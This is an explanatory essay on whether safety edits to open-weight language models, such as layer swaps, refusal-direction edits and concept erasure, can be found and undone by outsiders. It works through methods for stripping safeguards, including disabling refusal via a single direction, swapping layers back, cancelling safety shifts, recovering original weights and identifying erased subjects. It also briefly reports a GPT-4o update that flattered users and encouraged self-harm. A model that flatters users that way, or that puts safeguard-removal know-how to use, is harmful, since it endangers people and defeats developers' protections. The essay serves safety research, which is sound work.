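# Do safety changes that developers cannot explain become liabilities once model weights are public?

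## What is an opaque safety modification, and in what sense could it be a liability?

An opaque safety modification is a change to an AI model's internal numbers that makes the model safer by a method its developer can carry out but cannot fully explain. Researchers make such changes by copying parts of one model into another, by erasing a concept, or by strengthening the internal signal that precedes a refusal. Many of these methods are attractive because they need little or no retraining. But once a developer publishes the model for download, outsiders can inspect the altered numbers and change them again. They may easily find and remove a protection that the developer does not understand.

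### Weights, layers and directions

A language model converts text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists in many steps, and uses the result to predict the next token, which is a word or word fragment. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine these transformations. A model with "8B" in its name has about eight billion weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. In the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment with over 100 expert contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish open-weight from open-source models because most publishers of weights do not release their training code and data.

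The steps are grouped into layers. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model often used in research, has 28. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers for each token separately. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. If the stream holds (1, 1) for a token and a layer computes (2, 0), the next layer receives (3, 1). Real streams hold thousands of numbers per token. The values a model computes while processing a text are its activations, which change with every prompt while the weights stay fixed.

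A direction is an arrow in the space of possible activations. Suppose that at some layer the average activation is (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference, (2, 0), points along the first axis, so the first number in a new request's activation measures how closely the request resembles the harmful group. A refusal direction is a direction of this kind that separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers.

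Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight difference, which is a set of matrices (grids of numbers). The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. A matrix with rows (2, 4) and (1, 2) has rank one because every output is a multiple of (2, 1). *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) describes low-rank adapters, usually known as LoRA, as a method that freezes the original weights and trains low-rank matrices that are added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank eight needs 65,536.

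### Swaps, erasures and refusal edits

A layer swap replaces some layers of one model with the matching layers of another that started from the same weights. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on English safety examples and other copies on ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. To build a hybrid of the safety copy and a language copy, their procedure compares how much each copy's weights changed, relative to their original size, in each layer or each attention and MLP block. Where one copy changed clearly more, the hybrid takes that copy's weights, and elsewhere it averages the two.

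Concept erasure is meant to remove a model's knowledge of a chosen concept. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) defines the goal as a lasting change to the weights after which the model scores no better than chance on questions about a concept, such as Harry Potter, and performs as before on everything else. The erasure should also withstand deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) sets a similar goal and works on the MLP weights, which earlier research had identified as a kind of memory. In image generators, erasure is meant to stop the model from drawing a chosen person, style or object. A knowledge edit is related but narrower. It is a small computed change that replaces one stored fact with another, such as the city where the Space Needle is located.

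Refusal-direction edits push activations toward refusal. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, start from a finding by Arditi and colleagues that removing a single direction can disable refusal, and do the opposite. They compute a safety direction *s* from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Every matrix *W* that writes into the residual stream then becomes

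W′ = W + α · s · w̄ᵀ

where w̄ is the average row of *W* and α sets the strength. The added matrix has rank one. Take a toy matrix that passes its input through unchanged, with *s* = (1, 0) and α = 0.1: an input of (2, 2) now comes out as (2.2, 2), slightly further along the safety direction.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a conditional version to repair models that lost some of their refusals during fine-tuning for medicine, law or finance. The method isolates the part of each matrix that is most active on harmful prompts, then adds the original model's refusal direction only through that part. The effect should therefore be strong when a request resembles those prompts and close to zero otherwise.

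### Degrees of opacity

"The developer does not understand the change" can mean several things, and opacity is better treated as a matter of degree.

In the most opaque cases, the developer knows only which operation they carried out. The layer swap comes close to this. Shin and Hwang's selection rule measures the size of weight changes and does not explain how a model comes to refuse. They chose its two settings by comparing benchmark scores. They did observe that safety fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B changed the middle layers most, though the pattern was less clear for Bengali and Swahili. This hints at where the effect arises, but a large change in a layer does not prove that the layer produces it.

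A developer who knows which parts of the model carry the effect has gone further, usually by intervening on those parts and observing the result. To decide which refusal direction to inject and at which layer, Chhabra and colleagues tried six combinations on a medically fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7b-chat. The best overall was the original model's direction, injected at the layer where the fine-tuned model's own direction lay. Against GCG, an automated search for text that defeats refusals, this combination cut the attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that draw a harmful answer) from 31% to 4%. They reasonably based their choice on the test results, and only afterwards looked for a reason why the original direction worked better than the fine-tuned model's own.

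Knowing where a change works is also weak evidence of how it works. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They scrambled the subject of a sentence, restored the activations at one group of layers at a time, and measured how much this recovered the right answer. They then edited the same facts with ROME, a knowledge-editing method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix. The edits did not succeed best where tracing placed the fact, as they should have if editing works by overwriting a fact where it is stored. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at the layer ROME uses by default and near zero at most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average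 success was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. So a developer can find a place where an edit reliably works and still be wrong about the mechanism. These experiments concern facts, so applying the lesson to refusals is an inference, but the locations for the layer swap and the refusal edit are also chosen largely because changes there work.

A modification is least opaque when the developer knows why those parts produce the behaviour and what would break it. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026), a perspective on computer models of cells, points out that a simulation can reproduce an observation without capturing its cause, since many mechanisms give the same output. Understanding requires identifying the responsible components, predicting what happens when they change, and explaining why the system behaves one way rather than another. Similarly, a safety modification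 can achieve a high refusal rate on a benchmark without the developer understanding why it works. A harder test is whether the developer can predict which later fine-tuning, prompt or edit would bring the harmful behaviour back.

It is unclear how often anyone can meet that standard. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a model's computations, which Elhage and colleagues (2021) compared to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Two of the leading teams have since moved away from pursuing that goal in full. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly useful problems, and Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. By contrast, Cammarata argues in *Neural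 Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Even if Cammarata is right, understanding what individual neurons do is not the same as being able to predict how a particular modification will fail.

### Three senses of "liability"

A safety modification is most plainly a liability when outsiders can reverse it, restoring the behaviour or knowledge it was meant to remove. Bengio and colleagues regard the safeguards of open-weight models as much easier to remove than those of closed ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, go further, holding that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. In their view, a defence can only increase the effort needed to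 reverse a modification, so it makes sense to compare modifications by how much effort each takes to undo.

A modification can also create false confidence before release if the developer's own tests are misleading. Suslik and colleagues tested erasure on 18 concepts with open-ended and multiple-choice questions. After an erasure method called RMU, the small model Gemma-2-2B-it answered only 7.3% of open-ended questions about the erased concepts correctly. When given four options, it was right 43.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A developer who had run only the open-ended test would have thought the knowledge almost gone. The gap is a sign of suppression, which blocks the use of a capability but leaves it in the weights. A developer who cannot explain a modification has little besides such tests to rely on, so a badly chosen test is more likely to mislead them.

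The last sense is disclosure, where the change reveals something outsiders did not know. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that erases a few individuals from an image generator to protect their privacy. The original model can depict those people and countless others, so it does not reveal whom the company chose to protect. The edit may reveal their names, and an attacker would then know whom to target. This can happen even if the erasure works perfectly, and whether or not the company understands its own edit.

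### What an outsider holds, and for how long

Outsiders who have only the released weights can run the model on prompts of their choice, record its activations, fine-tune it, and switch off any separate filter that came with it. This is enough to compute a refusal direction, which requires only comparing the model's activations on two sets of requests.

An attacker who also has a reference model, meaning an earlier or related version, can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly which matrices changed and by how much. Deng and colleagues assume an attacker who has the edited weights, the public base weights and a list of ordinary words, but does not know which erasure method the publisher used. This assumption is realistic because many modified models start from a base that anyone can download. Most of the difficulty in their method lies in working out what the change means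 after subtraction has located it.

Several models fine-tuned from the same original can reveal its weights. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) considers an attacker who has several LoRA fine-tunes of one model but not the model itself. Each fine-tuned weight matrix is the original matrix plus its own low-rank addition, and the attacker tries to recover the shared original. Where this succeeds, releasing the fine-tuned models in effect releases the original too, even if the developer withheld it.

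Developers cannot recall model weights once they are public. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and restored the earlier version after outside evaluation found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers, but existing copies keep working and nobody has to install a corrected version. So if someone works out the mechanism of an opaque modification a year after release, the developer can use the discovery only in future models, while an attacker can use it on every copy already in circulation.

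### The claim as premises

The argument that opaque modifications become liabilities on release has four steps:

1. Developers do not understand the safety modifications they make.
2. That lack of understanding makes the modifications easier for outsiders to find.
3. Outsiders can undo what they find.
4. Better understanding would have prevented this.

The argument depends mostly on its causal steps, 2 and 4, and either could be false even if the other steps are true. A modification might be easy to find because it is compact, which has little to do with whether its developers understand it. Developers often make modifications compact on purpose. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) reports that on Zephyr-7B, erasure by unrestricted fine-tuning damaged general capabilities, whereas low-rank editing erased the target and left other knowledge largely intact. Chhabra and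 colleagues restrict their edit for a similar reason. A thoroughly understood modification could be just as small and easy to find. A modification could also be easy to find because a reference model is public, which depends on what someone chose to publish.

An attacker may not need to find the modification, because ordinary fine-tuning might restore the unwanted capability if it is still in the weights. In that case, the risk comes from the surviving capability, whether or not the developer or the attacker understands the modification.

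Understanding how a safety modification works can help attackers as well as defenders. The discovery of the refusal direction gave attackers a way to disable refusal and gave Abu Shairah and colleagues a way to strengthen it. Understanding would have prevented a reversal only if it had led the developer to make a sturdier modification or to decide not to publish the weights.

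## Why do layer swaps make a model safer, and can outsiders swap the layers back?

Layer swaps are a good first test of the argument because their developers can say exactly which weights they copied but not how those weights produce a refusal. If opacity makes a change easy to find and undo, layer swaps should be easy to find and undo.

### Adding and swapping task vectors

A task vector is the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and the base model it started from:

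τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

where θ stands for all of a model's weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the idea of editing models by adding and subtracting these vectors. Adding several to one base gave a model that performed well on all of their tasks. Subtracting one removed a behaviour, such as writing toxic text, while performance elsewhere held up. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), addition relies on the vectors being roughly perpendicular, so that they do not interfere with each other. Even then the arithmetic is only approximate, because a network does not respond to its weights in a simple additive way.

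A layer swap reduces the interference by using the two vectors in different layers. With a safety vector and a language vector from the same base, layer *l* of the hybrid is

θ(hybrid, *l*) = θ(base, *l*) + m · τ(safety, *l*) + (1 − m) · τ(language, *l*)

Setting m = 1 takes the safety copy's layer, m = 0 takes the language copy's, and m = ½ averages them.

Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues developed the method for mathematics (*Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, 2024). They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English maths problems and other copies on general instructions in Swahili, Bengali, Telugu or Japanese. They first tried keeping only the largest weight changes in the maths copies, but the maths gain was lost unless more than 70–80% of the parameters kept their updates. Then they reset the first five and last two of the 32 layers to their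 base values, and the maths skill remained. Earlier research had linked these outer layers to language, so the team replaced them with layers from the language copies. The hybrids beat the individual copies and other merging methods by 10% on average on a maths test in the four languages.

Layers from different copies fit together because the copies were fine-tuned from the same model. Bandarkar and colleagues also tried putting averaged layers as buffers where the swapped layers meet the others, but found no statistically significant benefit. They suggest this is because their short fine-tuning runs had not moved the copies' internal representations far apart.

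### How well safety swaps work

Shin and Hwang replaced the maths copy with a safety copy and automated the choice of layers. For each copy, their rule converts the layers' relative weight changes into shares that add up to one. If a layer's two shares differ by more than 0.001, the rule picks one copy's version of that layer. Otherwise it averages the two. The average share in a 32-layer model is about 0.031, so a small difference is enough to decide a layer. The rule considers only the sizes of the changes, so it would select the same layers if the "safety" copy had been trained on an unrelated subject and its changes had the same sizes.

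They tested the hybrids on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages. The table gives the percentage of answers that Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, labeled unsafe. The hybrids in the table are those built from whole layers.

| Model and language | Base | Language copy | Safety copy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 36.1 | 54.8 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Bengali | 36.6 | 36.9 | 16.6 | 24.8 |
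| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 14.7 | 17.8 | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Telugu | 42.8 | 41.8 | 24.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, Korean | 11.0 | 40.1 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, Bengali | 17.0 | 20.1 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, Swahili | 27.2 | 27.9 | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, Telugu | 33.5 | 41.2 | 34.3 | 33.7 |

The swap worked best in Korean, where it more than reversed the harm done by language training. In Swahili on Qwen3 8B it did not help at all, probably because the safety copy was no safer than the base in Swahili. English safety training had cut that model's unsafe answers from 21.9% to 1.9% when it was tested in English.

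The Swahili figures are also the least reliable. Shin and Hwang had people label answers to 50 prompts per language, working from Korean translations. Qwen3Guard's labels matched theirs for every Korean answer but for only 70% of the Swahili ones. A second judge, based on Gemma 3, classified 55.9% of the Llama base model's Swahili answers as unsafe, nearly four times Qwen3Guard's figure. But by both judges' ratings, Qwen's Swahili hybrid was no safer than the base model.

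Averaged over the four languages, the Llama safety copy was slightly safer than the hybrid (16.0% unsafe against 18.7%), but the hybrid scored one or two points higher on tests of general knowledge, reading and maths. The swap is therefore a compromise between safety and language ability, and a developer who cared only about refusals would do better to publish the safety copy.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, address a different problem, the loss of refusals when someone fine-tunes a safe model for an ordinary task. They also train a safety copy, but they merge it in only at layers that fail a test. The test starts from V, the weights of the aligned chat model minus those of its unaligned base. For a fine-tuning update ΔW in the same layer, it computes

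ρ = cosine similarity of ΔW and VVᵀΔW

Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If chat training changed only the first output of some matrix, a later update that changes only that output scores 1, and SafeMERGE leaves it unchanged. An update that mostly affects the second output scores close to 0, and SafeMERGE blends it with the safety copy's update.

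After fine-tuning on maths problems, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 27.8% of the prompts in the DirectHarm benchmark, up from 5.0%. SafeMERGE reduced this to 7.5%, while maths accuracy fell only from 27.4% to 27.0%. For Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, the harmful share fell from 25.3% to 8.2%, well below the original model's 18.2%. The reduction was smaller for a Llama model fine-tuned on medical questions, from 12.5% to 8.1%.

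Shin and Hwang's rule measures the size of a change, whereas this test compares its direction with that of an earlier change, V, which included safety training. But V contains everything that chat training altered, including tone and format, so a low score does not show that an update damaged refusal. Djuhera and colleagues chose the threshold and blending weights by comparing results, and found that merging more layers made the models progressively safer. They can identify which layers to correct, but they do not explain what those layers do.

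### Why might the middle layers matter?

Shin and Hwang saw the largest safety changes in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the earlier claim in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* that a small group of neighbouring middle layers is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. One test compared activations layer by layer, for pairs of harmless requests and for pairs with one harmless and one harmful request. The two kinds of pair looked alike in the early layers and separated quickly in the middle, and the gap levelled off in later layers. A second test multiplied the weights of candidate layers by a constant and counted how often the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. A layer counted as a safety layer if scaling it up as well increased these refusals.

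Only the first part has replicated well. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) found the same three phases in four models with ten different sets of harmful requests. They repeated the scaling test without the original evaluation code, which was unavailable, and could not reproduce the published refusal counts. Their results also changed with the test questions. On Llama 2, refusal counts peaked at several possible end points for the safety layers, from layer 16 to layer 29. So harmful and harmless requests separate in the middle of these models, but nobody has shown that safety occupies a fixed block there.

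A more direct experiment supports both halves of that conclusion. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on harmful examples until the models stopped refusing. Throughout each answer, they then replaced the activations at one layer with those from the same model before fine-tuning. Refusal returned abruptly once the replaced layer was deep enough, at around layer 15 to 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The later layers could still produce a refusal if they received the right input.

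Lee and colleagues tested whether the layers up to that depth held the model's safety by freezing layers 0 to 17 and repeating the training with 100 harmful examples. The refusal rate fell from above 90% to at most 1%, as it had without the freeze, and the depth at which clean activations restored refusal moved up to layer 27 or 28. They also found that freezing the exact blocks that the safety-layers research had published for four models preserved no more refusal than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. The original research had reported success, but it had tested backdoor and ordinary instruction data. Freezing did help when the data contained only a few harmful examples, so it can protect a model when such examples are included by accident.

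Middle layers may therefore be a convenient place to add safety but not the only one. That would explain why a swap can work even though the rule for choosing layers is crude. It would also mean that a successful swap is poor evidence about the mechanism.

The sizes of the weight changes may also be a poor guide. *SLDR* (2026) found that strengthening a layer can make a model refuse more or less, depending on the layer, and size alone doesn't show which effect a layer has.

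An exploratory experiment in 2026 found similar evidence at a finer scale, using a copy of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The experimenter searched 1,008 small components for those that made the answers safer when they received activations from the original model. Pasting these activations into 17 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 27 out of 36 test questions. The original model answered 30 safely. The components that fine-tuning had changed most were not the ones that affected behaviour most, and the rank correlation between amount of change and effect on behaviour was slightly negative (−0.17).

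If this held for refusals, Shin and Hwang's rule would often pick the wrong layers but still succeed, because whole layers contain so much else. But the evidence is thin, since the experiment used one training run and a few dozen questions, and concerned medical advice rather than refusals. Pasted activations also carry the effects of all earlier layers, so copying the weights of the same heads might not work.

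### What comparison with other models reveals

Finding a layer swap takes none of this knowledge if the parent models are public. Take a model with four layers and let a single number stand for the weights in each. The safety copy's changes from the base are 1, 4, 3 and 2, or shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The language copy's changes are 10, 2, 4 and 4, or shares of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Shin and Hwang's rule then gives this hybrid:

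| Layer | Base | Safety copy | Language copy | Hybrid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 20 | Language copy |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 14 | Safety copy |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 13 | Safety copy |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | Average |

An outsider who has both parents can work out the last column by comparing the layers. Layer 1 matches the language copy exactly, layers 2 and 3 match the safety copy, and layer 4 is halfway between the two. In a real model the match would be unmistakable, because each layer has so many numbers to compare (over 200 million in Llama 3.1 8B).

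Someone with only the language copy would still see that layer 1 is unchanged and that the other three are not. If they guessed that layer 4 was an even average, they could work out the missing safety weights, since 2 × 13 − 14 = 12. Someone with only the base would learn much less. All four layers differ from it, by 10, 4, 3 and 3, and they couldn't tell from those figures which change came from safety training.

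SafeMERGE would probably leave a different trace. Its updates are low-rank adapters, and the sum of two adapters can have a rank as high as their ranks combined. An outsider who subtracted the public chat model's weights from the released model's might therefore identify the corrected layers by the higher rank of their differences. Separating the safety part from the task part would be harder, because many pairs of updates have the same sum.

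Even if the developer withholds the original model, outsiders can recover its weights from several low-rank fine-tuned versions. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* describes a method called Spectral DeTuning, which alternates between estimating the original weights and estimating each version's low-rank change until the original plus each change closely matches that version.

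A small example shows why recovering the original weights takes several fine-tuned versions. When a matrix has non-zero entries only on its diagonal, the rank of a change to those entries is the number altered. Suppose the original diagonal is (5, 5, 5) and each fine-tune changes one entry. Given only the versions (6, 5, 5) and (5, 7, 5), an outsider can't tell whether the original was (5, 5, 5) or (6, 7, 5), because both candidates differ from each version in one entry. A third version, (5, 5, 8), rules out (6, 7, 5), which differs from it in all three entries.

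Real models needed more versions. Five fine-tunes from a public marketplace were enough to recover the image generator Stable Diffusion. For the language model Mistral 7B, the experiments used 12 versions that had been through instruction training and eight that had also been trained on human preferences. In both Mistral experiments, the recovered model's text closely matched the original's. The method doesn't require training data or running the model.

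The method needs the versions to share an ancestor, which can also be checked by subtracting one version's weights from another's. Two low-rank fine-tunes of the same original differ by a low-rank matrix. When the researchers added a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a group of descendants of version 1.5, they could identify it because its differences from the others had full rank. The method does not cover full fine-tuning, where the changes can have any rank. It also wouldn't work on a single published hybrid with no public relatives.

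### Swapping the layers back

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an outsider can reverse a safety layer swap, so any answer is an inference. That inference is strongest when the unsafe parent model is public. In the toy example, the unsafe parent is the language copy, and replacing every layer of the hybrid with the language copy's layer gives (20, 12, 14, 14), which is exactly the language copy. This achieves nothing, because the outsider could have used that model from the start. The safety problem in this case comes from publishing the language copy, and understanding the swap better would not have solved it.

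Shin and Hwang's test of different layer boundaries is close to swapping some of the layers back. They varied how many layers of a Llama hybrid came from the Bengali language copy. With six bottom and four top layers from that copy, 17.8% of answers were unsafe. With ten bottom and six top layers, 30.2% were unsafe, compared with 36.9% for the language copy itself. The rise was uneven across the settings in between, but it suggests that putting layers back gradually restores unsafe behaviour.

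An outsider who has only the base model could reset chosen layers to their base values. Whether this works should depend on which layers they choose, since Bandarkar and colleagues' maths copies kept their skill when seven outer layers were reset. The result would be no more unsafe than the base model, apart from whatever the remaining language layers contribute. On Qwen3 8B in Korean, for example, the base model gave unsafe answers to 11.0% of prompts, compared with 40.1% for the language copy.

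Outsiders may be able to remove the added safety without fully reversing the layer swap. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes a network that makes an unsafe adapter safer by shifting its weights. Its developers tested the case where a publisher has the network and trains an adapter to cancel the shift. Cancelling less than half of the shift in the weights undid all of its effect on behaviour. The shift was a learned correction to an adapter, so the result may not carry over to swapped layers.

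Undoing only the strongest part of a change is less dependable. Lee and colleagues tried to repair models damaged by harmful fine-tuning by removing the two largest directions from each matrix of the weight difference. When the harmful fine-tuning was short and limited to the attention blocks, the repair returned refusal to between 76% and 100% on four models. On Llama 3.1 8B, harmful fine-tuning for eight passes through the data instead of three reduced the repaired refusal rate to about a third of the clean model's. A fine-tune designed to spread its changes across more directions defeated the repair completely. Lee and colleagues were trying to restore safety, but someone trying to remove it would use the same arithmetic. Compactness matters when an outsider has to guess which part of a change to undo, but an outsider with the right reference model can subtract the whole change, however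 widely it is spread.

An outsider who has neither the parent nor the base model can still fine-tune the hybrid to stop refusing, without needing to know that layers were swapped.

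## Does a weight change reveal what was erased?

An outsider who works out that a developer swapped some layers learns little else. But erasures and knowledge edits have a target, such as a person, an artist or a fact, and comparing the weights from before and after the change may reveal it.

### The algebra of a knowledge edit

ROME and its successors treat an MLP matrix as a memory that pairs keys with values, as *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) describes. The key, k, is the list of numbers that enters the matrix when the model processes the last token of a subject's name. The matrix W converts it into a value, Wk, which later layers use to produce facts about the subject. To replace a fact, the developer computes a new value that leads to the desired answer. The edit must then change W so that its output for k shifts by r, the new value minus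 the old one.

The simplest change that does this is the outer product of r and k, which multiplies every number in r by every number in k. (This assumes that k has length one.) With k = (0.6, 0.8) and r = (1, 0), the weight difference is

ΔW = r · kᵀ, with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0)

When the input is the edited subject's key, (0.6, 0.8), the first output changes by 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 and the second by 0, as intended. The edit doesn't affect a subject with the key (0.8, −0.6), since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. But anyone who subtracts the old weights from the new ones will find the edited subject's key in the first row of the result.

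Real keys overlap, so an edit to one subject can disturb others. ROME limits the damage with a correction:

ΔW = r · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C summarises the keys of many other subjects, estimated from Wikipedia text. Suppose those keys rely heavily on the first number, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first row of ΔW becomes about (0.21, 1.10). This row still changes the output for k by exactly 1, but mostly through the second number, which other subjects use less.

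The row no longer looks like the key, but multiplying it by C gives about (0.82, 1.10), which points in the same direction as (0.6, 0.8). The correction therefore hides nothing from an outsider who can estimate C, which requires only a public model and some ordinary text.

### Recovering the subjects of an edit

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) used this algebra in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* to attack ROME and two methods that edit many facts at once, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They assume the attacker has the weights from before and after the edit, knows which editing method the developer used, and has a list of candidate subjects that includes the edited ones.

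For a batch of edits, the rank of the weight difference normally equals the number of edited facts. After the correction for C, the rows of the difference span the same space as the edited keys. A name can't be read directly from a key, so the attack uses the original model to compute each candidate's key and measures how much of it lies in that space. In the toy example, a candidate with the key (0.6, 0.8) scores 1, (0.8, −0.6) scores 0, and (1, 0) scores 0.6.

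The attack would fail if a subject's key depended strongly on the surrounding sentence, because the attacker does not know which sentence the developer used. Sun and colleagues found that, at the edited layer, the model directed more than half of its attention to the subject's own tokens, and the keys stayed nearly the same from one sentence to another.

When the researchers edited 50 or 100 facts in Llama 3 8B, the attack picked out 99% of the subjects from a list of about 2,000. On GPT-J and Qwen2.5 7B it found between 93% and 100%, depending on the method and the number of edits. With a list of ten million candidates, drawn from names in the film database IMDb, the attack still found 96% of 100 subjects edited with MEMIT in Llama 3 8B. It also identified every subject of a single ROME edit, although that result rests on only five edits for each model and dataset.

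Access to the weights was important because the effects of many edits overlap in the outputs, while the weight difference preserves the space of edited keys. An attacker who could only compare the two models' output probabilities found 68% of 100 subjects edited with MEMIT in Llama 3 8B, and 45% of those edited with AlphaEdit.

Identifying which fact about a subject had changed was harder. An edited model is usually far more certain than the original about the edited fact, so the attack ranked 1,000 sentence templates by how much the model's uncertainty had fallen. On CounterFact, a set of factual statements, the right template was among the top 20 for 94% of MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, but ranked first for 51%. On zsRE, a set of questions, the figures were 76% and 33%. The attacker's first guess at the original answer was right for 32% of the CounterFact edits and 7% of the zsRE edits.

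Some of these failures came from imprecise edits. An edit about where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created also raised the model's confidence in sentences that would suit a company, such as where its headquarters are, so the correct template ranked 17th. An imprecise edit can therefore obscure which fact the developer changed while still revealing whom it concerned.

### Hiding the subject among decoys

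Sun and colleagues also propose a defence that mixes the keys of real but unrelated subjects into the weight change. In the toy example, adding a decoy with the key (0.8, −0.6) at full strength gives a mixed key of (1.4, 0.2), which becomes the first row of the weight difference. The output for the true subject still changes by 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1, but an attacker now finds a direction that matches the true subject and the decoy equally well.

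Camouflage also has a drawback. In the toy example, the output for the decoy changes by 1.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, so the edit disturbs the decoy as much as its real target, and stronger camouflage disturbs the decoy more.

The same trade-off appeared in Llama 3 8B. Without decoys, the average rank of 100 subjects edited with MEMIT was 51 among about 2,000 candidates, close to the best possible average of 50.5. At a camouflage strength of 5, the average rank was 394, and 96% of the edits still worked. But the share of correct answers about the decoy subjects fell from 51% to 36%, and with AlphaEdit it fell from 52% to 22%. At a strength of 7, fewer than half of the AlphaEdit edits succeeded. A developer would be protecting one person's privacy by making the model less accurate about others.

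Decoys protected single edits much less. Even at a strength of 9, the true subject of a ROME edit had an average rank of 17 on CounterFact and 30 on zsRE, so an attacker could check the top candidates by hand.

Sun and colleagues prove that the weight difference alone cannot show whether a developer used decoys. The proof does not cover attackers who combine the weight difference with other evidence, such as the model's answers about likely decoys. Their experiments used the original attacks and did not include an adaptive attacker who expected decoys.

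### Identifying erased concepts in image and video models

Knowing the editing method is an advantage because it provides the formula to invert. TRACER, which Deng and colleagues developed for image and video generators, works without that knowledge. It uses the edited and base weights and a vocabulary that includes the erased concepts.

TRACER looks for the inputs that the weight changes respond to. For each changed matrix, it computes ΔWᵀΔW, which removes the output side of the change. In the toy edit, this gives k · kᵀ, with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), which depends only on the key. Removing the output side lets TRACER add up evidence from matrices with different output sizes, provided they receive the same kind of input. It then encodes each word in the vocabulary and reduces the influence of features that most words share.

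TRACER takes the word that accounts for most of the change as the first suspected target, then repeatedly looks for the word that best explains what is left. Once it has found all the real targets, no remaining word should stand out, so the point where the leading word's advantage falls sharply indicates how many concepts the publisher erased.

Deng and colleagues erased everyday objects, such as churches, with official versions of published methods, and used a standard vocabulary of 1,000 object names. They counted a result as correct only if TRACER named every erased object and no others. For each method, the table gives the largest group of objects they erased at once and the lowest accuracy for any group size.

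| Generator | Erasure method | Largest group | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (images) | UCE, ScaPre | 20 | 100% |
| | MACE, Sculpting, FIA | 10 | 100% |
| | ConceptPrune | 10 | 94% |
| | FMN | 5 | 100% |
| | ESD | 5 | 94% |
| | SPEED, STEREO | 3 | 100% |
| | AdvUnlearn, Meta-Unlearning | 1 | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (images) | UCE | 5 | 94% |
| | EraseFlow | 5 | 100% |
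| FLUX.1 (images) | ScaPre | 10 | 100% |
| | EraseAnything | 3 | 100% |
| CogVideoX-5B (video) | VideoEraser, Refusal | 3 | 100% |
| Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B (video) | Refusal | 3 | 100% |
| | VideoEraser | 3 | 90% |

Results for artistic styles were similar, with failures only when ESD erased ten styles together (92% accuracy). Small differences between methods probably mean little. For example, when ESD erased five objects, accuracy was 94% in the main experiment but 100% in a later one with 50 models.

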